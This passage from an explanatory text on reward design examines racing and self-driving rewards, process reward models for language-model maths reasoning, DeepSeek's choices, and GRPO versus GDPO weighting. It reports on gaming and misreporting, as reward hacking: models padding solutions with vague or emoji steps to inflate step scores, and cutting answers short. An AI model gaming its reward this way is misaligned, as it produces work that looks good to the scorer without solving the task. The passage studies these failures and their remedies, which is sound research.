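Wurman and colleagues set separate reward weights for each of the three tracks, each of which also had its own car. The reward for the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 kilometres per hour, also used different terms. On the other tracks, the penalty for leaving the course grew with the square of the speed, so a car at 300 was penalised four times as much per second as a car at 150. Squaring the speeds at Sarthe would have produced extreme values, so the designers made the penalty there proportional to speed. They doubled it at two difficult sections, where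 they also withheld the passing bonus from cars that left the course. They dropped a penalty for skidding. They also added the penalty for unsporting collisions, because raising the general collision penalty had made the agent very timid.

The changes at Sarthe responded to specific problems with speed and collisions, so they are good evidence that copying the reward unchanged would have been risky. They don't prove that the weights had to differ, because the team doesn't report training an agent for one track with another track's weights, and a compromise might have worked on all three tracks.

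The result also depended on how people selected policies to race. Training saved thousands of policies, and a committee chose among them using race results, collision counts, videos and test drivers' opinions. At Sarthe in October, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one after that. A reward that sometimes produced a bad policy could still succeed, because people could reject that policy.

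### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Race drivers accept some contact, but a car on a public road shouldn't set off if it is likely to crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors, and could calculate the necessary returns for nine of them.

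The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return. This happens when, for example, a car earns 50 points for getting halfway and loses only 10 for crashing.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying put. Let $p$ be the probability of a successful trip. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

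$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Each failed trip covers half the distance, so the car at this point drives

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a successful trip}$$

per collision. Suppose that a successful trip of 10 kilometres earns 100 points, a trip that ends in a crash earns −300 and staying parked earns 0. The two options are equal at $p = 0.75$, which means one collision every 35 kilometres. A car that crashed every 40 kilometres would therefore earn more by driving than by staying parked.

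Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving over parking when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

Reweighting can correct all nine on this test, because a large enough collision penalty makes any given crash rate unacceptable. But the penalty may have to be very large. In the example, requiring a million kilometres per collision would mean a return of about −10 million for a crash, compared with 100 for a successful trip. Returns that far apart can make training unstable, and an agent that still drives badly would learn to stay parked, much as GT Sophy pulled over.

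In response to this objection, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or keeping the true penalty as the goal and raising the training penalty towards it as the agent improves. The temporary rewards disappear by the end, so they don't change which policy is finally optimal. The audit doesn't test this schedule.

Besides collision penalties, another problem was that 13 of the 19 papers clearly rewarded ways of driving that usually help, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. In the racing game, the car kept to the centre of the track even where a better line was available. In the detailed group, eight papers had such rewards, and none of them separated these from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe.

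The audit examines reward functions, not how the trained cars drove. It also calculates returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with discounting. A car that in theory earns points for crashing may still learn to avoid crashes in a simple simulator, where avoiding them also lets it go further. But nobody could use these rewards to decide whether a car was safe enough to drive.

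### Scoring the steps or the answer

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes a series of reasoning steps and then an answer. A program can check the answer against the correct one and give a final reward. This reward is sparse, so some developers also use a process reward model, a second neural network that scores each step to provide intermediate rewards.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of competition problems. Leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the return was

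$$\alpha \sum_{k} r_k + (1 \text{ if the answer is correct, otherwise } 0),$$

where $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ and $\alpha$ is the weight on the step scores. The model became less accurate than one trained on correct answers alone, and its solutions grew much longer.

In one example, the model had to find a term of a number sequence. Its first steps were vague headings such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Later steps were single words or emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were enough of them to bring the return to about 146. A correct answer could contribute at most 1 to that total.

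A smaller $\alpha$ wouldn't remove the incentive to pad solutions. Suppose a needless step scores 0.1 and the model has room for 1,000 of them. At $\alpha = 1$, they add 100 points. At $\alpha = 0.001$, they add 0.1, which is too little to justify giving up a correct answer. But the model can still solve the problem and pad the solution, just as the boat with a time limit could circle until the last moment and then finish. At a very small weight, the penalty for drifting might stop the padding, but then the step scores would hardly guide the model either.

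Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, the vague headings get a reward of zero, and an emoji that scored 0.20 gets $-0.7$. Extra steps can no longer raise the return. The weakness is that good steps also get zero, so the step scores can only discourage bad steps. The reward for a correct answer has to give the model a reason to write anything.

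The second remedy, Delta, replaces each score with the difference between the scores of adjacent steps and drops the last step's score. Most of the terms then cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so a hundred extra steps with the same score add nothing to the total. The remaining scores can still depend on what the model wrote, so the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't carry over. In training, both remedies stopped the collapse for several models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems.

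Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. They value a solution by its weakest step:

$$\min(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n).$$

Suppose two planning steps score 0.8 and 0.7 and a wrong calculation scores −0.4. The sum is 1.1 and the minimum is −0.4. Three more planning steps at 0.8 each would raise the sum to 3.5 but leave the minimum unchanged. The method assigns this minimum as the return for every step up to the weakest one, and zero for the steps after it.

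In one of their training examples, the model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made planning more likely and the wrong steps less likely, which pushes the model towards planning without solving anything. Training on the minimum made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues found that training collapsed at the start in all three models when they summed the step scores. When they used the minimum score instead, training on step scores alone gave results comparable to training on rewards for correct answers, in about 30 percent as many training steps. The best model also received about a tenth of the usual rewards for correct answers and averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

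The minimum doesn't remove every exploit. In the example, a model that stopped after the two planning steps would have a minimum of 0.7, higher than if it tried the calculation and got it wrong. Cheng and colleagues also saw models cut their answers to one step or none. They avoided the one-step answers by changing the baseline against which the algorithm compares rewards. When the final-answer checker wrongly accepted long, repetitive solutions, training collapsed within five updates.

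### Why DeepSeek avoided learned step rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that it had trained to reason with reinforcement learning on a large scale. Its developers tried process reward models early on and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the reasons from DeepSeek's report:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
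- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned model of step quality "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up makes the whole process more complicated.

DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check answers and format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that rewards from a model become easier to exploit as training goes on, and that some tasks have no reliable rule to replace them.

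Later results cast doubt on "inevitably" but not on the first two reasons. Cheng and colleagues found learned step scores useful for training, but only in mathematics, with a scoring model trained on human judgements of individual steps. Legal arguments and software designs are harder to divide into clear steps, and experts may disagree about whether a step was a mistake.

### Weights that cancel out

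Many developers now train language models with GRPO, the algorithm from the boat-track experiments with language models. It standardises the rewards within each group of answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

An answer with a positive $A_i$ becomes more likely. When the reward has several parts, the usual method is to standardise their weighted sum.

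This can make a weight irrelevant. Suppose a model tries a hard question four times and is wrong every time, but two of the answers use the required format. If the format is worth $w$ points, the rewards are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both proportional to $w$, so $w$ cancels. A format weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 1, except for the effect of a tiny constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero.

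Cutting an intermediate reward to a hundredth of its size may therefore change nothing on the questions the model can't answer. If the intermediate reward has a loophole, the model will keep learning to exploit it from those questions. The weight matters again once a group contains both right and wrong answers. Even then, parts of the reward that vary a lot can dominate the total despite the intended weights, as *Decomposer* (2026) points out in work on turning music into code.

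*GDPO* (2026) changes the order of these operations. It standardises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then standardises across the whole batch of questions. Its example shows a second problem with the usual order. Consider two answers to a question, with two rewards worth 1 point each:

| Total rewards of the two answers | Usual order | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
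| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

The table shows GDPO's values before it standardises them across the batch. Under the usual order, an answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added newer methods, calls this loss of information "reward collapse". In a test on using software tools, GDPO did better than GRPO on both correctness and format.

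With GDPO, a designer has to apply the weights after the first standardisation, since they would otherwise cancel for every question. A format weight of 0.01 then has a small effect on the hard question too, as the designer intended. But GDPO standardises every reward, whether or not it is worth pursuing. If two step scores differ by 0.001 because of noise in the scoring model, standardising them makes the difference as large as that between a right and a wrong answer.

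### Repairs that developers report

DeepSeek's report also describes how the company repaired a reward. It first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, and the model mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward for correct answers gave the model no reason to avoid this, but mixing languages may not have earned extra points, so it wasn't quite an exploit. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the text became easier to read and the model performed slightly worse.

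DeepSeek reports that, even with the repair, the finished model might still reason and answer in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists two other changes, an earlier round of training on written-out reasoning and a later round of reinforcement learning on human preferences. Either could also have made the text more readable.

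It is also impossible to tell from Sony AI's account how much the new weights contributed, because the team was trying to win a race and sensibly changed several things at once. In the last week before the July event, it changed other training settings along with the collision penalties. Before October, it changed the training scenarios, the network's size, and the agent's inputs, rewards and opponents.

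The team did change the reward alone in some later experiments. When it removed parts of the collision penalty, the agent became more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsporting. This shows that the penalties were needed, but removing a term reveals little about how far its weight could change before the agent failed. Finding that out takes many training runs, and each GT Sophy run in traffic took 7 to 12 days. Berner and colleagues say that they could not test every detail of their system because of the cost of their experiments.

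Published rewards are also a selected group. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards had used trial and error, as had most practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in their audit, and they suggest that designers had probably noticed any and adjusted the reward before publishing. Readers see the final weights, but not how many others failed or how agents behaved under them.

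Even a successful set of weights is hard to reuse without knowing the other settings it was used with. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. The time step matters, for example, because a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 point per second in a simulator with ten steps per second, and 2 points in one with twenty.

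*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) is a rare report of step rewards that failed to help. The researchers tried many kinds, including weighted mixtures with the reward for the answer. They divided the reasoning into steps in different ways and scored the steps with fixed rules, another language model and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards helped with any of the three model sizes or on either of the two datasets. Even the step rewards that looked plausible suited only one kind of problem, and the ones that suited linear algebra were very different from the ones that suited logical inference.
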